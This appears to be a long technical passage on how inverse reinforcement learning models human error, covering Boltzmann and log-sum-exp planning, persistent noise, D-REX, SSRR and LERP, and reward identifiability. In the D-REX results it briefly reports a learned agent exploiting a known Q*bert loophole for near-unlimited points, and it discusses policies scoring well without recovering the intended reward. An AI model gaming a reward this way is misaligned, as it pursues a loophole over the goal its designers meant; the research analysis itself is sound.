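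If she doesn't foresee this, she compares 8 with 6, takes the edge path and falls on 27% of her walks. If she does foresee it, the last step is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, the last two are worth 0.9 × (−1 + 7) − 2 = 3.4, and all three are worth 0.9 × (−1 + 3.4) − 2 = 0.16, so she goes inland. The two walkers want the same things and are equally clumsy, but they take different paths because only one of them foresees her clumsiness.

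In this example, the probability of a slip doesn't depend on how much worse off it would leave her. In the Boltzmann model it does, so at β = 1 it hardly matters whether she foresees her slips. Falling at the last step would leave her 30 worse off, and she would do it about once in ten trillion times. At β = 0.1, she falls often enough that the edge path's value under the Boltzmann average is 3.0, well below the inland path's. But her choices are then so erratic that she goes inland on only 57% of her walks when she plans with that average, compared with 45% when she plans with the maximum.

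Biased beliefs can produce the same contrast. In Shah and colleagues' grids, any move may fail and send the demonstrator sideways. Their overconfident planner takes the shortest path past a large penalty, and their underconfident one makes a long detour around a penalty it would probably never have hit. An observer who saw someone walk safely along a cliff a few times couldn't tell whether she misjudges the ground or her own ability to keep her footing.

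The Boltzmann average can fall when one of the actions improves. With Q-values of 1 and 0 and β = 2, the average is 0.881. If the worse action's value rises to 0.1, the average drops to 0.872, because the person picks that action more often. Rawat and Rust note that the log-sum-exp, like the maximum, always leads to a single solution. That guarantee doesn't extend to the Boltzmann average when γ is close to 1.

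### Noise inside the maximum

The log-sum-exp looks arbitrary in the table, but it follows from the random scores used earlier to derive the Boltzmann model. With Gumbel noise, the chance that the highest score is below x was exp(−S e^(−βx)), where S is the sum of exp(βQ(s, a)) over the actions. Since S e^(−βx) is the same as exp(−β(x − (1/β) ln S)), the highest score has the same Gumbel distribution as the noise, moved to the right by (1/β) ln S. The mean of the noise is about 0.577/β, so

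average highest score = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)) + 0.577/β

This is the log-sum-exp plus a constant. In a task that never ends, the constant raises every state's value equally and changes no choices. In a task that ends, like the walker's, longer routes would accumulate more of these constants. Rawat and Rust avoid the problem by shifting the noise so that its mean is zero.

If the demonstrator expects to choose this way at every future step, the log-sum-exp replaces the maximum throughout the value computation:

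Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))

Economists and computer scientists arrived at this equation separately. John Rust derived it in the 1980s for *dynamic discrete choice*, the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. An optimal planner always does the same thing in the same state, so he needed to explain why real people whose recorded circumstances are identical do different things. He attributed the differences to passing moods that the analyst can't see. The maximum causal entropy model from the previous section gives the same values and choice probabilities, but it does so by rewarding the demonstrator for choosing unpredictably.

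The two accounts differ on whether the extra value is real. Rawat and Rust explain that in Rust's model, the entropy term is the average reward that those unseen moods contribute. Someone with two equally good restaurants nearby is better off than someone with one, because she can go to whichever suits her mood. Rawat and Rust find it unclear, from an economist's point of view, why anyone should care about the entropy of her own policy.

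If the noise is miscalculation, the extra value is an illusion. Suppose a planner estimates the values of two equally good actions, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, and takes the higher estimate at face value. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The errors average zero, and the distance between them averages 2σ/√π, so the higher estimate is too high by

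σ/√π ≈ 0.564σ

on average. Neither estimate is biased by itself, but picking the higher one favours errors in the upward direction.

The inflated value then feeds into the value of the state before it, where another maximum inflates it again. If every state has two equally good actions, the total inflation is 0.564σ × (1 + γ + γ² + …), or 5.64σ at γ = 0.9. The inflation is much smaller where one action is clearly better. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.28 for two equal actions but only 0.025 if they differ by 1. Random errors in the value computation therefore bias the planner towards paths with junctions. With σ = 1 and no discounting, a path with five junctions, each with two equally good turnings, seems 2.8 better on average than an equally good path with none, so she would often walk two extra steps to take it.

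For small groups of equal options, normal and Gumbel noise inflate the value by nearly the same amount. With two equal actions, normal noise with the same standard deviation as Gumbel noise at β = 1 inflates the value by 0.72, compared with 0.69 for Gumbel noise, as given by the log-sum-exp.

A simulated demonstrator can be both noisy and explicitly biased. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) simulate demonstrators that use the log-sum-exp backup but plan with an incorrect transition function or discount factor.

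### Fresh noise and persistent noise

Rust's derivation requires noise to be drawn anew at every decision. But errors in the value computation can persist across decisions, as when someone memorises a wrong distance from a map.

Suppose one of a commuter's two routes is worth 1 more than the other and β = 2. If she draws new noise each morning, she takes the worse route on 12% of mornings, and the chance that she takes it ten mornings in a row is 0.119¹⁰, about 6 in ten billion. If she draws the noise once and keeps it, the chance of ten in a row is 12%, because one error causes all ten choices. In that case, as with the distracted walker, a learner that multiplies the probabilities will be overconfident, because the other nine mornings add no evidence to the first.

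An experimenter can't distinguish noise that is redrawn each time a choice is presented from noise that persists by observing a single answer, but can do so by presenting the same choice twice. If people err 12% of the time and the noise is redrawn, their two answers will differ in 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or 21%, of pairs. If the noise persists, the answers will always match.

### The Boltzmann policy distribution

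A human model can include persistent errors by applying the exponential to whole policies. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume that a person settles on one policy π, with probability density

p(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has adopted a bad one sticks to it. The distribution serves as a prior, and each action the person takes updates it.

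In the example of the two routes to the office, suppose the commuter can have only three policies: always the worse route, always the better one, or a coin toss each morning. We score each policy by its average value on a single morning, which is 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. At β = 2, the prior probabilities are 9%, 67% and 24%, so she takes the worse route on the first morning with probability 21%. After she takes it on the first four mornings, the second policy is ruled out, the first has a probability of 85%, and the chance that she takes the worse route again on the fifth is 93%. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model with a known reward, that chance is still 12%, because the model's predictions depend only on her present state and not on what she did there before.

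A realistic task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a state and a vector of random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each vector corresponds to one policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. To make predictions, they sample thousands of trajectories from these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from the trajectory so far. None of this requires human data if the reward is known.

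They tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The players often repeated the same inefficient move when they returned to the same situation. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the next move no better than random guessing. The new model, given less than three minutes of a player's behaviour, predicted it almost as well as a network trained to imitate people on separate recordings of the game.

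The result is good evidence that deviations persist within a person, at least over a few minutes in a game, but it doesn't show why. A habit, a memorised mistake and a bias would all help the model, because it learns from whatever the player keeps doing. The prior ranks policies by how much reward they earn and gives no extra weight to mistakes that most people share, so it represents persistent noise better than it represents bias. It also assumes that people are close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan left using it to learn an unknown reward to future work.

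Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners for the game and paired them with a network that imitates recorded human players. Partners trained with the new model did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three layouts. Whether a partner could remember the simulated human's earlier moves made little difference, even though the new model was designed to use that information. They suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

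### Where human variability comes from

Psychologists have tried to establish whether people's inconsistency comes from noise in computing values or noise in choosing. Both make behaviour vary, so telling them apart requires experiments in which they have different effects.

Choices between gambles suggest that people's computation of value is itself noisy. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people face the same two gambles twice. When the gambles have similar average payoffs, people change their choice about 25% of the time. They do so in only 2 to 5% of cases when one gamble is clearly better, even if the average payoffs are still close. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better than a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10, but the average payoffs differ by only £1. Noise in the final choice should affect both kinds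 of pair about equally. If people instead vary in how they convert money and odds into value, their choices will vary for the first kind of pair but not the second, where every sensible conversion favours the same gamble. Sanborn and colleagues find this the simplest explanation, though they acknowledge that people may just have a separate ability to spot an obviously better option.

A second method is to make the computation longer. Noise in the computation should build up as people combine more pieces of evidence, while noise in the final choice should stay the same. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people combined several visual cues to predict an outcome. Noise in the computation accounted for almost all of the departures from ideal performance. The experimenters also repeated sequences of cues and found that about two thirds of the departures were random and the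 rest recurred.

Noise in learned values affects behaviour differently from noise in choosing. Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs, and analysed 154 people in one sample and 142 in another. Their model included random errors in updating an option's value after each payoff and a Boltzmann rule for choosing, and it needed both sources of noise to fit the data in every condition. People with noisier choices switched between the options much more often (a correlation of 0.71), but people with noisier learning switched slightly less (−0.14). An error in a stored value persists and affects later choices, so it causes mistakes without causing more switching.

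The balance between the two sources can also change. When the better option could change without warning, people chose more variably but updated their value estimates more precisely. This suggests that some of the variability is useful, since people have to try the other option to find out that it has improved. Findling and Wyart (2024) report in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making* that moderate noise in the computations of artificial neural networks helps them adapt to uncertain conditions.

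In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) used repeated choices to separate fresh noise from persistent noise. People played more than 150 short games with two slot machines. Without telling them, Wang and Wilson gave them each game twice, several minutes apart, with the same early payoffs. The players' choices in the two versions differed less often than fresh noise alone predicts, but far more often than they would if every error depended only on what the players saw. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability comes from a fixed response to the payoffs on display, which leaves at most 86% for random noise. The 86% is an upper limit because unrecorded factors, such as what happened in the previous game, may have determined part of it.

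Most of the variability in these tasks therefore seems to arise anew with each judgement, which gives some support to the standard assumption. However, Sanborn and colleagues add that the noise isn't independent. When people make a series of estimates, their errors resemble recent ones, and the resemblance fades slowly. Real noise therefore lies between independent errors and permanent ones. Large errors are also more common than a normal distribution predicts.

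Few of these experiments involve planning several steps ahead, which is where the altered Bellman updates have most of their effect. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. They compared a standard model, which plans over the whole future, with a mixture of planners with different horizons, weighted according to the situation. In held-out episodes, the mixture's most likely action matched the person's 65% of the time on the road and 72% on the motorway, compared with 55% and 63% for the standard model.

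Kim and colleagues' planners have more foresight than the short-horizon demonstrator in the simulations, because they use a learned estimate of what lies beyond their horizon, while she treats it as worthless. The mixture is also more flexible than the standard model, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, Kim and colleagues cite separate work on large-scale route prediction in which a ten-step horizon did at least as well as an unlimited one. Both results suggest that people plan less far ahead than the standard human model assumes, and the mixture's success suggests that assuming a single horizon for each person is also too simple.

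## Adding noise to demonstrations on purpose

The human models so far all describe mistakes already in the demonstrations, but a learner can also add mistakes on purpose. It makes the demonstrator's behaviour worse in a controlled way, infers the reward that was lost, and then searches for behaviour that earns more reward than the demonstrator did.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually finds a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, and a system that optimises such a reward rarely does much better than the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proposed D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) to get past this limit in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*.

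### From a copy to a ranking

D-REX first trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, a technique called *behavioural cloning*. The trained network usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average.

D-REX then runs the copy at several noise levels. At noise level ε, the copy picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise acts normally. D-REX labels every trajectory from a lower noise level as better than every trajectory from a higher one, so no one has to rank the trajectories by hand.

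Next, a second network learns a reward for each state by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these labels, using each trajectory's total learned reward as its score. This step comes from T-REX, an earlier method that needs ranked demonstrations (*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, 2019). Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy that earns the most learned reward.

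The learned reward depends on what changes with the noise. Suppose a simulated robot jogs at noise level ε = 0, stumbles at ε = 0.5 and barely moves at ε = 1. Forward speed falls as the noise rises, so the network rewards speed, and the robot can then get a higher reward by running faster than the demonstrator did. Anything equally common at every noise level has no effect on the ranking.

A ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which is consistent with any demonstration. Brown and colleagues calculate that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each correct, randomly chosen comparison halves the set of possible weights on average, so seven comparisons remove 99% of it. But D-REX's comparisons aren't random, because they all compare variations of one policy.

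### When more noise isn't worse

D-REX assumes that the copy's expected true return, J, is lower at higher noise levels:

J(π_ε) < J(π_ε′) whenever ε > ε′

Adding noise to the demonstrations on purpose replaces a detailed model of the human. The demonstrator must be clearly better than someone acting at random, but she doesn't have to be close to optimal.

To justify the premise, Brown and colleagues count mistakes. Suppose each state has n actions, only one of which is best, and the copy misses it with probability q at every step. With noise, the chance of a mistake becomes

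(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − 1/n)

This rises with ε only if q is below 1 − 1/n, the error rate of random choice. With four actions, random choice errs 75% of the time, which is 37 or 38 mistakes in 50 steps. A copy that errs 20% of the time makes about 10, so the ranking is almost always right. But a copy that errs 70% of the time makes about 35, and in roughly a quarter of such pairs the random trajectory will have fewer mistakes. In a test on a simulated robot, T-REX tolerated only up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order.

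The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, give the example of a robot that is idle for the first two seconds. Noise does little harm during those seconds but a lot in the middle of a manoeuvre, so a trajectory with more noise can easily turn out better than one with less. They add that noise produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. A simulated cheetah acting at random stays roughly where it is, so the ranking contains no examples of running backwards, which is worse than staying still.

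D-REX can correct for a demonstrator's noise, but it tends to treat her bias as a preference. The walker who wrongly believes that the gate is locked always takes the road, which is worth 6.2 to her, although the lane is worth 8. A noisy copy of her sometimes takes the lane, so its average return rises with the noise, up to 7.1 at ε = 1. D-REX ranks the noisier walks lower and so learns a reward that penalises the lane. In a longer task she might do much better than random overall, so the premise that noise lowers return could hold for whole trajectories but be false at this junction. If she knew that the gate was open and only occasionally missed the turning, extra noise would add more of the same mistakes, and the ranking would be correct.

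### What D-REX achieved

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, using demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents whose training had been stopped early. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. It scored 2,072 on the one-legged Hopper, where the best demonstration scored 1,168, and 973 on the two-legged HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 188. Behavioural cloning did better than D-REX only on Pong. GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, did better on Hopper and Pong. Each score comes from the best of three training runs, as judged by the true reward, so the scores somewhat overstate typical performance.

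For the games, Brown and colleagues also trained an agent on a constant reward of 1 per time step, to check that D-REX had learned more than to stay alive:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
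| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

An agent trained only on the constant reward outscores the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so D-REX's success on those games is weak evidence that it learned what the demonstrator was trying to do. (On Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.) The results on Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing.

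For each game, Brown and colleagues also helped D-REX by adding four recordings in which the player does nothing, and ranking them last. Without these, the agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive.

### Fitting a curve instead of a ranking

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores the distances between them. Suppose three trajectories, from least to most noisy, have learned totals r₁, r₂ and r₃. For any fixed gap between r₁ and r₃, the Luce rule fits the labels best when

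r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

because moving r₂ towards either end loses more on one comparison than it gains on the other. This holds whether the middle trajectory has 50% noise or 1%. The objection is strongest if the learner can score each trajectory separately. D-REX scores states, and a trajectory with 1% noise shares most of its states with the noiseless one, so in practice their totals should be closer than the formula implies.

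Chen and colleagues measured how performance really falls by adding noise to trained agents in five games and five robot tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted the results almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. Their method, SSRR, estimates such a curve without access to the true reward:

1. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that also produces a reward, gives a first policy and a rough first reward.
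2. A program runs the policy at 21 noise levels and scores each trajectory with the rough reward.
3. SSRR fits a curve to the scores, σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀, where η is the noise level and the other four numbers are free.
4. A new network learns a reward whose total along each trajectory matches the curve at that trajectory's noise level.

Chen and colleagues also added noise while training AIRL, so that the rough reward would be more reliable for noisy behaviour. They compared SSRR with D-REX on three simulated robots:

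| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

The curve accounts for only part of the improvement, because the source of the trajectories also matters. On Hopper, with trajectories from behavioural cloning, the correlation between learned and true totals was −0.02 for D-REX and −0.05 for SSRR. With trajectories from the noise-trained AIRL, the correlations rose to 0.88 and 0.94. On Ant, however, trajectories from the noise-trained AIRL gave 0.20 for D-REX and 0.97 for SSRR.

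In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced the S-shaped curve with straight lines, quadratics and exponentials, and got comparable results. On HalfCheetah, a hand-picked straight line averaged 4,947, against 1,149 for the fitted S-curve. When they removed the curve and trained the new reward to match the rough one, the learner no longer surpassed the demonstrations. They suggest that the important constraint is that noisier behaviour must score lower, which D-REX already had.

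### Noise in the demonstrator's estimate of reward

D-REX and SSRR make no claim about why the demonstrator falls short. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, start from an explanation. In their method, LERP, the demonstrator plans well but misjudges the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + bε

Here ε is Gumbel noise and b sets its size. They argue that this adds an error of about bε / (1 − γ) to each Q-value. The demonstrator picks the action with the highest noisy Q-value, so by the usual Gumbel argument she follows the Boltzmann model with rationality coefficient (1 − γ) / b. Noise in the reward therefore looks the same as noise in the final choice.

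The step from reward to Q-value is questionable. Dividing by 1 − γ treats the same error as repeating forever, but Huo and colleagues say that the demonstrator draws a new error at every choice. Independent errors would partly cancel, so at γ = 0.9 the standard deviation of their discounted sum would be about 2.3 times that of a single error, not 10 times.

In practice, LERP differs from D-REX less than the theory suggests. Huo and colleagues can't add noise to a reward they don't know, so they still create the worse trajectories by adding random actions to a copy. Their analysis enters through the ranking. For noise levels η > η′, LERP divides the difference in learned reward by

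√(ln η − ln η′)

before applying the Bradley–Terry model. To be equally confident in a label, the learner then needs a reward difference 7.4 times as large between noise levels of 95% and 5% as between 95% and 90%. This answers the complaint that D-REX ignores distances, but it imposes a fixed shape of its own, in which the same step in noise counts for more at low levels, whatever the task.

Huo and colleagues compared LERP with D-REX, GAIL, behavioural cloning and other methods on five simulated robots and seven Atari games, again with partly trained agents as demonstrators. LERP had the highest average score on ten of the twelve tasks, including 2,809 on Hopper against 1,541 for D-REX. It scored below D-REX on Q*bert and below even behavioural cloning on Ant. Its reward ordered unseen pairs of trajectories correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for D-REX.

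### Higher scores without the right reward

A learner that outperforms the demonstrator hasn't necessarily recovered what she wanted. Brown and colleagues prove that an accurate reward is enough for better performance if the demonstrator is bad enough. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner is sure to surpass a demonstrator whose return falls short of the best possible by more than

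d + 2e / (1 − γ)

where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d measures how far the learner's behaviour is from optimal. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 already makes the second term 2. The theorem doesn't work in reverse, and the constant reward in the Atari games shows how a learner can surpass the demonstrator with very little knowledge of her goal.

In these experiments, a learned reward's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the resulting policy scored. Cui and colleagues ran SSRR three times on HalfCheetah and got correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.97, but the policies scored 1,727, 2,419 and −699. In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues created worse behaviour by giving AIRL fewer demonstrations instead of adding noise. On Ant, the learned reward correlated at 0.94 with the true reward, yet the policy scored 956, below the demonstrations'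 average of 1,298. Conversely, Huo and colleagues' best-scoring policy on Hopper came from a method whose rewards had a correlation of −0.62 with the true reward on trajectories better than the demonstrations.

The correlation between learned and true rewards is measured on a fixed set of trajectories, many of them noisy copies of mediocre behaviour. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour the learned reward rates most highly, which may be unlike anything in that set. Cui and colleagues point out that the correlation also cannot be computed when the true reward is unknown. Chen and colleagues had used it to choose which of five learned rewards to train on in their 2020 experiments.

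Most of this evidence concerns demonstrators who are undertrained rather than biased, and Cui and colleagues note that the robot tasks used in both their work and SSRR's all amount to running faster, which is easy to extrapolate. Chen and colleagues also tried SSRR on a real robot arm, which they guided through five weak topspin shots in table tennis. The trained robot's successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones, and it succeeded on 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for AIRL. This is good evidence that SSRR can improve performance at a goal the researchers specified, but it doesn't test whether the method can discover a goal they hadn't specified.

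### What later work kept

*PROF* (2025) uses the same premise to choose among reward functions that a language model has written as code. A candidate scores well if it assigns higher rewards to expert demonstrations than to other recorded trajectories and to artificially noisy ones. The method adds no noise to the last step of each trajectory, because a random change there could turn a failure into a success and make the label wrong.

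Other recent methods avoid generating bad behaviour. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) filters out the noisy parts of existing demonstrations and repairs them, while *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) scores the quality of demonstrations people have already recorded. Both work offline, which matters for real robots because random actions can be dangerous. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) still aims to surpass the demonstrator, but through exploration, and it uses added noise only to test robustness.

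*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) focuses on recovering the reward. It replaces the ranking with a stated limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal, and studies all the rewards consistent with that limit. The learner no longer has to assume that noise makes behaviour worse, but someone has to know roughly how far from optimal the demonstrator is.

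## What a correct human model recovers

D-REX and its successors can outperform a demonstrator without modelling why she errs. If a learner instead has an exact model of how she errs and unlimited data on her behaviour, the only rewards it cannot tell apart are those that would make her behave identically.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts all possible rewards into *equivalence classes*, each containing the rewards that would produce the same data under a given human model. Unlimited data can therefore identify a class but not a reward within it. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the class would lead the learner to do the same thing, which depends on how the reward will be used.

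### A demonstrator who never errs

Suppose the walker always chooses perfectly and always takes the lane. The lane is worth 8 to someone who doesn't mind mud and the road is worth 6.2, so a learner that already knows all her other rewards can conclude only that the mud lowers her reward by less than 1.8, beyond the usual 1 subtracted for a step. She may dislike the mud a little, be indifferent to it, or love it.

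A learner with no such knowledge can't even rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make every action equally good and any behaviour perfect. To rule it out, the learner has to assume that a perfect demonstrator takes each action that ties for best at least some of the time. Then, if she never takes the road, it must be worse than the best action.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which rewards remain possible under that assumption. We can choose any value for each place, then set the rewards so that the actions she takes deliver exactly that value and the actions she avoids deliver less, by any amount. For example, we can give the walker 1 for turning into the lane, −50 for turning into the road, and 0 for every other step. This reward predicts her behaviour perfectly, even though it gives her nothing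 for getting home.

Such a reward is good enough for an assistant that only has to choose the best route in the same environment. If the lane floods, it is no longer enough, because the walker has never shown whether she prefers the road or a third route. Skalse and Abate prove that perfect behaviour does not in general fix the ranking of all policies unless the task has one state and two actions, where knowing the best action is enough to rank both.

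A perfect walker also never visits the shop, so the learner never sees what she would do there. A Boltzmann walker sometimes takes every available action, so she eventually visits every place she can reach.

### Shaping and redistribution

The Boltzmann walker also reveals much more at the junction. With β = 1, she takes the road on 14% of her walks, and the learner can infer from the log odds that the lane is better by 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when β is known, her policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change, and that the same is true of a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model.

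The first is *potential shaping*. We choose a number Φ for each place, called its potential, with Φ = 0 wherever the task ends. We then add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the place it leads to, and subtract the potential of the place it starts from:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the gate has a potential of 5 and every other place has 0. Stepping into the lane earns −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 instead of −1, and going home through the gate earns 10 − 5 = 5 instead of 10. The lane is still worth 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8. Her choices don't change because the bonus she gets for arriving at the gate is taken away when she leaves. But someone who looked at each learned reward separately would wrongly conclude from the 3.5 that she likes the mud.

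The second change, *redistribution over next states*, alters the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning is worth 0.5 on average if winning is worth 5 and losing is worth 0. It is also worth 0.5 if winning is worth −4 and losing is worth 1, since 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.5. A Boltzmann chooser buys the ticket equally often in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether she wants to win or to avoid winning.

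Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the learner watched her. Shaping changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, which depends only on where she starts, and redistribution does not change any policy's total. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) combine this with an earlier theorem that two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A learner that correctly assumes either noisy model will therefore recover the full ranking, including the second-best route, which the perfect walker never revealed.

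The positive number appears in that theorem because β is unknown and her choices determine only the product of β and the Q-values. The learner can still find out that one mistake is twice as bad for her as another. It can also still recover the ranking, as in the example of the two prizes.

The missing scale matters if an assistant has to weigh the walker's reward against something outside it, such as another person's reward or the nuisance of interrupting her. The ranking is also reliable only if her β is the same everywhere. If she is more careful on main roads than in the lanes, and the learner doesn't know by how much, each junction has its own unknown scale, so the learner can't determine whether a mistake at one junction is worse than a mistake at another.

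### When the environment changes

The guarantee doesn't extend to new environments. If the ticket's chance of winning rises to 50%, it is worth 2.5 to someone who wants the prize and −1.5 to someone who dreads it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, the rewards that fit the old data can give an action any average value under the new probabilities. They note that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action rules out redistribution but not shaping.

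Economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually make that assumption, and they face the same ambiguity. As Rawat and Rust explain, the observed odds give the differences between Q-values in each state but not their level. If every state has the same number of actions, the policy gives one fewer number per state than there are rewards, which leaves one potential per state free to vary. The walker's task has five unknown rewards, and her choices at the junction give only one number.

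Rawat and Rust point out that one reward always fits a person's behaviour perfectly, namely the logarithm of the probability that they take each action. At β = 1, this gives the walker −0.15 for turning into the lane, −1.95 for turning into the road, and 0 for everything else. It is the true reward after shaping, with each place's value as its potential.

Suppose the council diverts the lane so that it leads back to the junction. An assistant with the true reward would take the road. An assistant with the log-probability reward would see a penalty of 1.95 for the road and 0.15 for each lap of the lane. Even endless laps add up to a penalty of only 1.5 after discounting, so it would circle for ever. Shaping is harmless as long as each bonus is attached to the place the walker reaches. Here the learner has attached the bonus for reaching the gate to turning into the lane, and the bonus stays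 there after the lane stops leading to the gate.

Economists usually fix this with an *anchor*, an action in each state whose reward they already know. Suppose the learner knows every reward along the road, and knows that going home through the gate is worth 10. The road is then worth 6.2. The observed odds imply that the lane is worth 1.8 more, or 8, so the reward for stepping into the mud is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. With an anchor in every state, the same steps recover every reward.

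A good anchor isn't always available. Rawat and Rust cite Lee and colleagues (2026), who modelled readers of serialised fiction and could plausibly assume that a reader who gives up on a story neither gains nor loses anything from then on. Such an assumption is harder to justify for most actions in most states. A model with a wrong anchor still fits the choices perfectly, so the error appears only in predictions about new environments.

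Another remedy is to watch the same person in a second environment. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that this determines the reward up to a constant if the two environments' transition probabilities differ enough. For the walker, a few weeks of watching her with the lane diverted would reveal more about her reward than years of watching her ordinary walks.

### A known bias can still hide the reward

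The guarantee about ranking covers only rankings made with the discount factor and transition probabilities that the demonstrator plans with. If she is biased and these are mistaken, an assistant meant to correct the mistake needs a ranking made with the correct ones, which the guarantee does not cover.

Suppose the walker's short-sightedness makes her use a discount factor of 0.5 per step, when the right factor by her own standards is 0.9, and suppose the learner knows both factors. She values the lane at −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and the road at 1. A second reward gives her 1.5 for stepping into the lane, 5 for going home through the gate, and the same as before along the road. Under this reward she also values the lane at 1.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4, so she behaves identically.

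At the right discount factor, the lane is worth 8 under the first reward and 6.0 under the second, while the road is worth 6.2 under both. The lane is therefore better under the first reward and the road under the second. Even with a perfect model of her short-sightedness and unlimited data, the learner can't determine which way she should go. A false belief causes a similar problem. If she thinks the ticket wins half the time, her choices determine its average value at a 50% chance of winning, but the assistant needs its average value at the true chance of 10%.

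In the earlier example with the short-sighted person and the two prizes, the learner reached a definite answer because it assumed that only the prizes carried reward. In practice, much of what a learner can recover depends on restrictions like this. Data from several people can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Yao and colleagues (2024) that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. In the walker's case, someone with the walker's reward and a discount factor of 0.9 would take the lane much more often under the first reward than under the second.

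Other patterns of discounting have their own equivalence classes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers the sophisticated planner, who foresees how her preferences will change, in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. If she chooses according to a Boltzmann distribution, her choices determine the reward up to a modified form of shaping. Any potential yields another reward that fits her choices, so the ambiguity is as wide as with ordinary discounting.

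### How errors can inform

A noisy walker reveals the full ranking of policies and a perfect one reveals only the best. This seems backwards, since we would normally rather learn from someone who makes no mistakes. Chan and colleagues argue that errors can be informative in general, and their argument can be set out in steps:

1. A learner can separate two rewards only if the demonstrator would behave differently under them.
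2. A perfect chooser behaves differently only if the set of best actions changes.
3. Some demonstrators who err behave differently even when the best actions stay the same.
4. The learner knows how this demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward.
5. The learner can therefore separate some rewards by watching her that it could never separate by watching a perfect chooser.

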